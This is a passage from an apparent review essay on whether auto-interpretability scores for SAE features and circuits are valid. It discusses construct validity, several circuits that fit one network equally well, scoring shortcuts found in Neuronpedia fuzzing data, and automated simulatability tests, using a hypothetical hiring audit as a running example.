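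Model rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a benchmark of social bias, agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. The safety benchmarks agree only weakly with each other, and Desai and colleagues point out that this may be because some are invalid or because their makers mean different things by the same word. Either way, calling a number a bias score or an interpretability score is not evidence of what it measures.

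Freiesleben and Zezulka turned Kane's approach into a procedure for benchmarks. Researchers state the intended inference, specify the conditions under which it would be valid, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. Their main case is ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs that computer vision researchers long used as the measure of progress in image recognition. When another team rebuilt the test set using the original method, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores therefore support the claim that one model classifies images better than another, but give much weaker support to claims about how often a model will be wrong on other images.

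Narrowing the claim in the same way may preserve part of what researchers infer from auto-interpretability scores. The claim "The labels from this SAE are more accurate than the labels from that one" could still hold after a change of scoring model that lowers every score, say from 0.90 to 0.75. The auditor's claim would not, because she needs to know how often a label is wrong, not which SAE has better labels. Experiments are needed to test whether rankings of SAEs are in fact stable.

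Low scores can also be hard to interpret. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, teams submitted 160 models to predict how the lives of about 4,200 children had turned out by age 15, using surveys that began at birth. The best model for material hardship scored 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and the best model for a parent's job loss scored 0.03. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that one must rule out that the sample was too small or that the surveys omitted something relevant before concluding that lives are inherently unpredictable. Similarly, a low auto-interpretability score could arise because the feature has no describable meaning or because the explaining model failed to find it.

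### When different teams supply the links

Kane's image of a chain assumes that each step begins where the previous one ended. A single testing company can arrange this, since it writes the test, collects the scores and studies what happens to the students. Evidence about AI models usually comes from several organizations that have not coordinated their studies. Reynolds states the resulting problem as a formula:

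$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1)\wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2)\not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2\circ C_1)$$

Here $\mathrm{Warr}(C)$ means that the evidence is good enough for the inference $C$ and its stated use, and $C_2\circ C_1$ is the combined inference that applies $C_1$ and then $C_2$. Two inferences can each have good support even when their combination has none.

This can happen when neither of the two studies tests for an error that matters. In Reynolds's hypothetical example, a model answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. A separate study finds that lawyers catch 99 percent of invented citations in memos drafted by a product built on a model. These results don't show that the reviewed memos are sound. If the product overlooks the decisive court ruling in 20 percent of cases, and the lawyers check only the citations in front of them, a fifth of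 the final memos are defective even though both studies are correct.

Vendors of legal research tools claimed that their tools' answers were free of invented content because the tools drew on trusted databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, they found invented content in more than 17 percent of queries.

Reynolds detects this kind of gap by comparing five things at each join: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The hiring audit could easily fail on all five. Suppose the developer scored labels on the original language model in spring, using passages from the web and an automatic scoring model, and recorded how many passages were correctly sorted. The employer uses a version with further training and has updated it since the test. The audit depends on a person with a deadline, who reads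 job applications and cares about faults found. A third team's study, in which auditors worked successfully with labels on yet another model, would not close these gaps just because everyone used the term "SAE features".

The studies can also match on every point and still fail to combine. Let $B$ be a label's detection score, $D$ whether the label is right or wrong, and $Z$ whether the auditor is misled. Reynolds's equation for such a case is

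$$P(Z\mid B)=\sum_{d}P(Z\mid D=d,B)\,P(D=d\mid B)$$

To predict how often auditors will accept wrong labels that score high, we therefore need to know how often they miss errors in high-scoring labels specifically. A study that averages over all labels gives only $P(Z\mid D)$. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 high-scoring labels are wrong and that auditors catch 90 percent of wrong labels on average. At that rate, they would miss ten errors. But a wrong label that scores high is probably wrong in a subtle way, and if auditors catch only 40 percent of such labels, they will miss 60.

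Evaluators may collect the data needed to discover this but publish only an average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish a model's response to every test item along with the total, because no one can tell from the total alone whether faulty items or irrelevant clues produced it. To show that this is feasible, the paper presents a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. For auto-interpretability scores, the equivalent would be to publish each feature's label and score, the passages, and the scoring model's answers. A later team could then check whether auditors do worse with one kind of label than with another.

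An employer can test the labels directly before the chain is complete. It can plant a known stand-in for race in some copies of the model it uses, give the copies to its own auditors, and count how many of the stand-ins they find with and without the labels. Reynolds calls this replacement, because direct evidence from the place of use takes the place of the longer inference from the benchmark, and considers it often the better course. The employer would learn whether its auditors can rely on the labels for faults of that kind, but not whether the score of 0.90 was a good reason to think so.

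## Evidence from definitions: does the score cover what interpretability means?

Comparing a metric's formula with a definition of interpretability can expose an unsupported claim before anyone collects data. It takes an afternoon, while planting faults in a model and hiring auditors to look for them is slow and expensive. Testers call what they learn from this kind of comparison content evidence. For example, anyone who reads the description of a driving test held in an empty parking lot can see that it doesn't cover merging into traffic.

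Content evidence is better for finding gaps in a measure than for proving that the measure works. The length of a mercury column isn't part of what "hot" means, but it tracks temperature very well. A metric that leaves out the reader could likewise track understanding. A gap in the definition therefore doesn't refute a metric, but someone has to test experimentally whether the formula tracks the missing part.

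### Whether interpretability is one construct

The comparison needs a definition of interpretability, but Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers didn't share one. Some wanted grounds for trusting a model. Others wanted clues about causes in the world, assurance that the model would work under new conditions, useful information for a human decision maker, or a check on fairness. These aims can conflict. The credit-scoring company FICO cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. But an applicant who knows that the formula includes her ratio of debt to credit limit can raise her score by getting a higher limit, even though she is no more likely to repay.

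Different aims don't prove that there are different constructs, since cooks and physicians use thermometers for different reasons but both measure temperature. Lipton's argument about the properties of models is stronger. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input and parameter has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand its training procedure, for example well enough to prove that training will reach a single solution. A linear model with 10,000 inputs is algorithmically transparent, but nobody can simulate it. A linear model with five inputs, each an obscure combination of other quantities, is easy to simulate but hard to decompose. To give both models a single interpretability score, someone would have to decide how much decomposability makes up for a loss of simulatability.

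Lipton distinguished all of these from post-hoc explanation, which conveys something useful about a decision without showing how the model reached it. People explain their own decisions this way, though nobody can trace those decisions through their brains. Lipton concluded that anyone making a claim about interpretability should specify a definition.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan went further in 2020 and argued that interpretability is often the wrong target. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarizes her reasons. Defining "interpretable" as "understandable" doesn't specify whether people have to understand the prediction, the inner workings or the justification. An account of the inner workings needn't supply a justification, just as describing a person's neurons doesn't justify their answer. People also usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as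 fairness, which they may be able to secure by other means.

In the hiring audit, the employer could submit pairs of applications that differ only in a suspected stand-in for race and compare the model's decisions. That would be better evidence about the stand-in than any score for feature labels, but it only works for a stand-in the employer already suspects. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted interpretability because nobody can list all such tests in advance, and Krishnan's argument doesn't solve that problem. She did not consider her case for abandoning the concept decisive.

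A construct can also survive Lipton's criticism if researchers define it relative to a user and a task. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) proposed asking to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is interpretable. It distinguished six roles: the system's creators, the operators who use it directly, the executors who make the decisions, the people whom the decisions affect, the people whose data trained it, and the examiners who audit it. A loan applicant wants to know what to change, while a lender may worry that an applicant who understands the model too well will game it. The same model can then score high for one person and low for another without contradiction. However, under this definition, a score calculated without reference to any user no longer measures interpretability for anyone in particular.

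Even grouping people by role may be too coarse. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) points out that people's needs change as they become familiar with a model, even if their job stays the same. A result from newly hired loan officers may not hold for the same officers a year later.

The choice of definition also determines how much content evidence can show. According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), Kane held that theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network and observable attributes do not. "How often these loan officers predict the model's decisions" is close to an observable attribute, so a good sample of officers and decisions provides most of the evidence needed to validate a score for it. "How interpretable the model is" is a theoretical construct, so validating a score for it takes more than a definition.

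### What the existing metrics cover

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) found 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining models at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three supported its method only with examples that looked reasonable, and one in five tested its method with users.

They also divided the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, which can serve as a checklist for content evidence. The table applies this checklist to the detection score for a feature's label.

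| Property | Question about the explanation | Does a detection score cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does it describe the model accurately? | In part: when the feature fires, not what it does |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behavior does it describe? | No |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | No |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | No |
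| Contrastivity | Does it separate this case from others? | In part, if the inactive passages include near misses |
| Covariate complexity | Are its terms meaningful? | To the scoring model, not to people |
| Compactness | Is it short? | No |
| Composition | Is its format clear? | No |
| Confidence | Does it include a measure of uncertainty? | No |
| Context | Does it suit the user's needs? | No |
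| Coherence | Does it agree with what people already know? | No |
| Controllability | Can the user adjust or question it? | No |

A metric doesn't have to cover all twelve properties, and adding them up would be a mistake because some can conflict. If a model has learned a strange rule, a correct explanation will also be strange and score badly on coherence. But calling the detection score an interpretability score requires either a reason to treat the other properties as unimportant or evidence that they vary with the ones the score covers.

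The number of metrics has grown since then. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, found more than 400 in 362 publications and merged them into 41 groups. ("VXAI" is their abbreviation for the evaluation of explainable AI.) They left out every metric that needs human participants, so their review can't show how often researchers test explanations on people. Eighteen of the 41 groups directly address fidelity, and three more do so in part. Twelve address plausibility, or agreement with human expectations. Only two address whether repeated evaluations give stable explanations. Only two had been used on natural-language explanations, the kind that auto-interpretability methods score.

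Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation. Barez and colleagues' scheme for evaluating work on networks' internals has five dimensions, including human interpretability. They warn that its thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and that its metrics are not the only correct ones.

### Size and faithfulness as stand-ins

Dembinsky and colleagues trace measures of an explanation's size to 51 publications. These measures make sense at the extremes, since nobody can hold a million parameters in mind. Lipton accepted this but denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature, because a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

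Size is also ambiguous. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path can contain 1,023 different questions. A person can follow one prediction in a minute without understanding the whole tree. A loan applicant may need only the ten questions that affected her, while an examiner looking for discrimination has to consider all 1,023.

Making a model smaller can mislead its reader. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Suppose frail people get vaccinated and catch flu more often than others. A model that includes frailty can show that vaccination lowers the risk. Deleting frailty makes the model sparser and easier to read, but vaccination may now appear to raise the risk, and a reader who then takes the weights as advice will wrongly conclude that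 it is better to avoid vaccination. Sparsity therefore underrepresents interpretability in Messick's sense, because it leaves out what the parts mean and what a person can do with them.

Faithfulness has a different gap because it doesn't require an explanation to be understandable. A printout of every weight in a network is a perfectly faithful account of its calculations, but no one can understand it. The circuit score that Mueller and colleagues use has the same limit, since the full network counts as a circuit of itself and scores exactly 1. They also compare circuits of different sizes, which rewards small ones, but a circuit of 12 components can be small and faithful even if nobody knows what any of them does.

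There is a good argument for measuring faithfulness without people. Nauta and colleagues cite researchers who fear that participants favor simple explanations that match their expectations, and so penalize methods that show what the network actually does. If a model identifies wolves by the snow behind them, participants may prefer a map that highlights the wolf, which would leave an auditor worse off. An auditor therefore needs faithfulness, among other things, and Dembinsky and colleagues recommend it as the most critical property when in doubt. But only experiments on people can establish whether a more faithful explanation teaches them more.

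### Several correct explanations of one network

A faithfulness score also doesn't show how many other explanations would have scored equally well. A small invented network illustrates the problem. Its task, called XOR, is to detect whether two switches, A and B, are in different positions. The network has four internal units. It adds the values of units 1, 2 and 3, subtracts the value of unit 4, and outputs "different" if the total is at least 1.

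| A | B | Unit 1: only A is on | Unit 2: only B is on | Unit 3: at least one is on | Unit 4: both are on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| off | on | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| on | off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| on | on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher deletes units 3 and 4, the totals become 0, 1, 1 and 0, and every answer is still right. Deleting units 1 and 2 instead gives the same totals. The researcher might infer from one remaining circuit that the network detects A alone or B alone, and from the other that it detects whether any switch is on and then rules out the case where both are. The circuits are equally small and accurate, so we can't use sparsity or accuracy to choose between them.

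Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether explanations of trained networks are identifiable. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR, tested every possible circuit, and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then searched for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit. One reason there are so many is that the same activations can allow several readings. If a unit's activation is 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many switches are on, the unit means "at least one" if the researcher sets the threshold between 0 and 1, and "both" if it is between 1 and 2.

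They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using interchange interventions to look for places in the network where each might run. They found 159 placements with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. When they repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five units, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks.

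These networks are tiny, and some of the multiplicity comes from a lenient criterion. In the invented example, each two-unit circuit gives the right answers but only half the network's total, so a score that compared totals would give each circuit 0.5 rather than 1. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed a causal test. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ, but argue that anyone who thinks they do should show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. *FlyHack* (2026) examines a vision model whose wiring follows a map of the connections in a fly's brain. Even in that model, the circuits that met a fixed criterion varied between trained copies and with how the researcher represented the circuit.

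A perfect score therefore shows only that an explanation is one of those that pass the test, not that it is the right one. An auditor who accepts the first explanation of the invented network might disable units 1 and 2 to stop the network from comparing the switches, but it would still compare them with units 3 and 4. If the units carried a stand-in for race, she would have certified the network as repaired while it still used that stand-in.

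Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it predicts the model's behavior and lets people control it. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but give the same predictions. The reply is reasonable, but it makes a score harder to achieve, because the researcher has to specify which predictions and which forms of control matter. The first story, for example, predicts every answer of the intact network but fails as soon as someone disables two units. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) makes a more general point about the equivalent systems it constructs. Each equivalence depends on a particular measurement, and another recording or intervention breaks it.

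Further measurements take more work for some claims than for others. A researcher can show that some circuit of at most ten components is enough for a task by finding one, but showing that no smaller circuit is enough requires ruling out all the smaller ones. Auditors often need to rule out every possibility in this way, since "the model does not rely on race" means that no route through the network carries race to the decision.

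Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that an explanation's fit to a model is well defined. This is compatible with the results of Méloux and colleagues, because two explanations can fit equally well on a well-defined measure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. Researchers would then report how much better one circuit fits than its rivals, which would show when several fit equally well.

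### Criteria for claims about mechanisms

In 2026 several researchers tried to specify what someone must show to support a claim about a network's mechanism. The most elaborate scheme is Mechanistic Validity, a website that sorts the evidence for claims of the form "this component carries out this computation". The site is unsigned, so readers can judge it only by its arguments. Its *The Five Validity Types* asks whether the claim concerns a coherent concept (construct validity), whether the instrument is trustworthy (measurement), whether the component really carries out the computation (internal), whether the result holds elsewhere (external), and whether the evidence supports how researchers interpret the result (interpretive). The last type was a response to findings of non-identifiability.

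The scheme gives each claim one of five verdicts, from "proposed" to "validated", rather than a total score. A claim is only as strong as its weakest type of evidence, much as in Kane's chain. The best-known circuit in a language model, which completes sentences such as the one about Mary and John, has partial construct evidence and "causally suggestive" internal evidence. According to the site, no published paper has reached "validated", yet Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* lists an analysis of modular addition in a toy network as "validated (within scope)". Perhaps "within scope" marks a lower grade, but the published tiers don't include it.

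None of the five types requires that anyone understand the explanation, so even a fully validated claim would support auditability more than understandability. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) gives a narrower checklist for claims to have found the smallest circuit for a task. It includes checks with different random seeds and different tie-breaking rules for removing components, because a circuit that fails them may be one of several equally plausible ones.

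Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, focus on the assumptions that researchers leave unstated. A causal claim needs identification assumptions, the conditions under which the data are enough to identify the cause. For example, someone who overwrites a component and sees the output change must assume that the new value did not activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that this happens. They changed a network's activations along a direction that seemed to represent a known feature, and the behavior changed as expected, but changing them along an unrelated direction had the same effect. For sparse autoencoders, the usual assumption is that the features are the model's own basic units. Leask and colleagues tested this in 2025 and found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the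 same data.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers from four lines of research and found none with a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a metric such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept the metric separate from the causal claim. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and a single person coded them, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common the practice is.

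They then had two people code 30 papers. Depending on how they settled disagreements, 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a metric for an assumption. Again none had a dedicated section, which Lin and Liu treat as their most robust result. It is weaker than it looks, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely show whether a paper has such a section. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The case for disclosure rests more on the logic of causal claims, and on failures like the one Makelov and colleagues found, than on these counts.

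Lin and Liu propose requiring authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. They expect critics to object that authors will paste in standard paragraphs, and they want reviewers to look for real tests. They also expect some researchers to reply that they are doing engineering, not causal science. Those researchers could avoid the rule by describing their results without causal language, and an auditor would then know not to rely on their papers when deciding which feature to disable.

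## Evidence from the scoring process: can a score be earned without a good explanation?

A metric can match its definition on paper and still produce its scores in the wrong way. Suppose a reading test asks ten multiple-choice questions about a passage, and the correct option is always the longest. A student could get full marks without reading the passage by choosing the longest option each time. Comparing the questions with a definition of reading would not reveal this fault, because every question is about the passage. Testers find such faults by studying how test takers arrive at their answers, and they call the results response-process evidence. In the hiring audit, this evidence concerns the scoring step. The auditor's interpretation of the labels' 0.90 score is correct only if the scoring model sorted the passages by applying the labels.

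Most current metrics use a language model in place of a human reader, so their scores depend on what that model responds to. In one respect, this is easier to study than human reading, because a researcher can give the model the same item thousands of times, changing one detail each time, without earlier attempts affecting its responses.

### Counting marks instead of reading

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) measured how well one can do on auto-interpretability tests without the explanation. The main data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with their explanations and scores. Chen took 500 random features from an SAE for the 2019 language model GPT-2 small, and 1,001 stored fuzzing runs. In a typical run, a language model judged the marks on 25 snippets of text, 20 that activate the feature and five that do not. Chen compared the language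 models with simple rules that use only the number and positions of the marks, not the explanation or the words in the snippets.

Such rules can work because the software marks active and inactive snippets differently. In an active snippet, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the highest one. An inactive snippet has no activations, so the software marks random tokens. It marks as many as the average number of active tokens in the active snippets, rounded up. That average includes tokens below the 30 percent threshold. Suppose the feature's activation in a typical active snippet is 10 on "stop", 2 on "calling" and 1 on "me". Only "stop" gets a mark, but three tokens are active, so each inactive snippet gets three marks. Anyone who notices this can answer "yes" to one mark and "no" to three. Across the GPT-2 runs, inactive snippets have 3.6 marks on average and active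 ones 1.9.

Chen's count rule answers "yes" unless a snippet has exactly the number of marks that the software gives inactive snippets. It reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models, which had the explanations, average 0.838. The comparison favors the rule because Chen supplies it with that number. A version without the number answers "yes" whenever a snippet has fewer marks than the most heavily marked snippet in the run, and it reaches 0.905. Chen devised this version after seeing the data, but fixed it before testing it on 500 new features, where it again beat the language models.

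| Scoring data | Rule that ignores the explanation | Rule's score | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 500 features | Count marks, given the number on inactive snippets | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 small, same features | Count marks, without that number | 0.905 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 new features | Count marks, without that number | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | Count marks, given the number on inactive snippets | 0.981 | 0.794 |
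| Gemma 2 2B, same features | Count marks, without that number | 0.837 | 0.794 |

The last difference in the table is too uncertain to show that the rule did better, because only 27 runs were available for Gemma 2 2B, a newer model from Google. The marks are also somewhat uncertain, because Neuronpedia does not store them and Chen had to reconstruct them by running a published version of the scoring code. That code reproduced the order of the snippets in every stored run, which makes a serious error unlikely, but Chen could not confirm that Neuronpedia had used exactly that version.

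Other scoring software has similar faults. In Chen's reconstruction of EleutherAI's current code, every inactive snippet has a mark at one fixed position, but only 4.3 percent of active snippets do. A rule that checks only this position scores 0.978. SAEBench avoids the problem because it uses detection, which shows passages without marks. The auditor's 0.90 is also a detection score, so counting marks could not have produced it.

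A predictor can also earn a simulation score without using an explanation. Neuronpedia cuts most of its GPT-2 snippets so that the feature's strongest activation falls on the middle token. A rule that always predicts activity only on that token reaches an average correlation of 0.73 with the true activations. In the data that OpenAI released in 2023, each neuron's five most active passages come first in the file. On 400 of these neurons, predicting constant activity throughout those five passages and none elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions, which used the explanations, reached 0.160. GPT-4 did not see the order of the file, so it could not have used this shortcut. The comparison shows that knowing roughly which passages are active can produce a higher score than GPT-4's word-by-word predictions.

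### What removing the shortcut changed

The success of the count rule proves that a shortcut exists, but not that any language model took it. To find out, Chen removed the shortcut and scored the features again. The limit on what any rule can achieve from the marks alone is

$$\mathrm{BA}\le\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\mathrm{TV}\right)$$

where BA is balanced accuracy and TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently the marks are distributed on active and inactive snippets. TV is 1 if no pattern of marks ever occurs on both kinds and 0 if every pattern is equally common on both. If inactive snippets always have three marks and active ones have three marks only 10 percent of the time, TV is 0.9 and the best possible rule reaches 0.95. Chen therefore gave each inactive snippet the marks of an active one, which brings TV down to about 0. The count rule fell from 0.969 to 0.499, no better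 than guessing.

Llama-3.1-70B, one of the two models that produced almost all the stored GPT-2 scores, scored 0.861 on the original snippets when Chen ran it again. Changing the marks shifted its score by only −0.001 (95 percent interval −0.005 to 0.003), so it had evidently not been counting marks. Gemma 3 27B did slightly better without the shortcut, though the software could not read the format of a quarter of its replies.

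The other original scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have relied on position. In the stored runs, it accepted active snippets 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. Llama's acceptance rate on the same snippets fell by only about 4 points, which suggests that Gemini's drop was not just because these snippets were harder to judge. Google has since retired Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Chen could not score the features with it again.

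Researchers mostly use these scores to compare SAEs, so a shortcut that raised every score equally would do limited damage. Chen checked one comparison by Paulo and colleagues, who reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for an SAE with 131,000 features and 0.73 for one with 16,000. Removing the shortcut changed the gap between the two SAEs by 0.004, much less than the published difference of 0.03. This is only mildly reassuring because, even with the original marks, Chen's scorer put the smaller SAE slightly ahead, by an amount that could be chance.

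Chen also tested whether cutting snippets around the strongest activation changes how individual features rank. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, simulated 49 features on the stored snippets and on new passages cut at random points. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, and by a criterion Chen had set in advance, the test did not show that cutting around the strongest activation had harmed the ranking. How much harm the test could have detected is unclear. When Chen planted an artificial clue in some passages, affecting half the features, the test detected no harm in any of 200 trials, but the clue had hardly changed the ranking, so there was little to detect. Jev's average score was 0.331 on the new passages, compared with 0.478 on the snippets. In a further experiment, Chen traced this gap to the new passages' greater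 length, not to the position of the strongest activation.

The evidence so far counts against treating the level of a fuzzing score as a measure of explanation quality. Published rankings of features and SAEs may still be correct. Chen found no proof that they are wrong, but one SAE comparison and 49 features are not enough evidence to confirm them.

### A test for dependence on the explanation

Chen proposes treating a score as evidence about an explanation only if it meets two conditions:

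$$\mathrm{score}(f;e)>S_{\mathcal G}\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{score}(f;\tilde e)\le S_{\mathcal G}$$

Here $f$ is the scorer, $e$ is the explanation, $\tilde e$ is an explanation of some other feature, and $S_{\mathcal G}$ is the best score any rule in a stated set $\mathcal G$ achieves on the same items without an explanation. The scorer must beat every such rule when it has the right explanation and lose that advantage when the researcher shuffles the explanations among the features.

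Shuffling is important because no one can list every shortcut. A language model might, for example, use the fact that marks on distinctive words tend to be genuine and marks on "the" do not. Chen's rules don't use the words, so they wouldn't reveal this shortcut, but shuffling would, because a model that relied on it would keep its high score when given the wrong explanation. Such shortcuts can be strong. A small network that Chen trained to predict activations on the stored snippets without any explanation reached 83 percent of the score of the same network trained with explanations.

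The stored GPT-2 fuzzing scores fail the first condition, even though Llama-3.1-70B seems to have ignored the marks. The test is about what a reader can conclude from the score, and someone who sees only "0.838" on those snippets can't tell whether it came from applying the explanation or from a shortcut that would have scored higher.

On passages cut at random points, some scorers meet the standard. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Predicting activation at the same position every time, using the best position chosen with hindsight, gave 0.015. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model, averaged 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Two open models of the same type as Jev, tested on OpenAI's neurons, scored close to zero with both right and wrong explanations. A developer therefore has to show that a particular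 scorer responds to explanations, even if other models have been shown to do so.

The developer in the hiring audit could run this check in a day by randomly reassigning the 1,000 labels and repeating the detection test. If the shuffled labels score 0.50, the original labels' whole advantage over guessing comes from matching each label to its own feature. If they score 0.85, correct matching adds only 0.05, and the original score of 0.90 gives the auditor little reason to trust the labels.

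### High scores for inaccurate explanations

An explanation can pass Chen's test and still be inaccurate, because a half-right label will still beat one from an unrelated feature. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) had already shown how large the remaining error could be in the first generation of these scores. They took 300 of the GPT-2 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's simulation test and checked those explanations directly.

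To check the explanations, the researchers had a language model write sentences containing words that each explanation covers, and recorded whether the neuron fired. The neurons fired on 64 percent of these words. The researchers also searched a large body of text for words on which each neuron fired, and found that the explanations covered 50 percent of them. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

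OpenAI's procedure could miss such errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5 percent, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score. The error in the label "the word 'stop'" went undetected in the same way when no snippet mentioned a bus stop.

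Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.1 between the OpenAI score and their own measure of accuracy. This is weaker evidence against the score than it seems, because all 300 explanations scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak within such a narrow range. The explanations also did much better than random pairings, averaging 0.56 on a scale that combines the two percentages, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons.

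The researchers also used interchange interventions to test whether a neuron affected the model's use of the concept named in the neuron's explanation, and found little or no effect. They suggested that single neurons might be the wrong units to explain, and most later work has moved to SAE features. But the weakness in the scoring did not depend on which unit was explained, and a detection test that uses random inactive passages has the same weakness.

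### Simulators that solve the task themselves

Forward simulation, which asks participants to predict a model's output, is expensive to run with people. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the participants with language models, which predicted the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. The language model received a description of the task, examples of the classifier's predictions, and lists of concepts that were important to those predictions. It then predicted the classifier's output on new texts, for which it received no further explanation.

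When the simulator knew the real names of the classes, explanations made no clear difference, and the researchers suspected that GPT-4o-mini was ignoring them and classifying the texts itself. If a classifier is right 90 percent of the time, a simulator that always gives the correct answer will predict the classifier's output with 90 percent accuracy while knowing nothing about how it works. The researchers also ran the test with the names replaced by codes, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". Explanations then helped, and three language models ranked the explanation methods similarly. The researchers acknowledged they had no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

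In September 2026, a team with the same lead author published *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a replication with newer simulators and more kinds of explanation. The team chose test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which meant that a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. On several data sets, simulators scored above 0.7 when given only the task description and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behavior. To score that high, they must have matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. Perhaps the same texts were hard for both the simulators and the classifiers.

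Adding explanations changed few predictions. For three of the four simulators, the gains were statistically significant or at least in the same direction, but they were small compared with the variation between settings. For the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the pattern reversed. The content of the explanations also seemed to matter little. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a concept that counted against the class. Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate another classifier generally lowered the score.

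Hiding the class names created a different shortcut. Poché and colleagues added a fake method whose only concepts are the names of the classes, so that its explanation of "Class_0" is "surgeon". This explanation contains no information about how the classifier decides, but it lets the simulator decode the labels and go back to classifying the texts itself. The fake method beat every real one. This result also casts doubt on the ranking of the real methods. A list such as "Dentistry, teeth" gives away the class name almost as clearly, so a method could rank first because its word lists are the easiest to decode.

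Barez and colleagues' formula for explanation utility subtracts the score the simulator gets without explanations. This removes the effect of the simulator's existing ability at the task, but not the benefit of leaked names, which appear only when the simulator has the explanation. The formula would count that whole benefit as useful explanation, so researchers need a label-leaking baseline as well as a baseline with no explanation.

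Explanations did sometimes help simulators, most clearly on a data set of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator could not easily work out the answer alone. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might use explanations better, but they would also be better at solving the task without them. Changing the task is a more promising remedy, and Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's errors and choosing problems that simulators can't solve from prior knowledge.

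### People and language models on the same task

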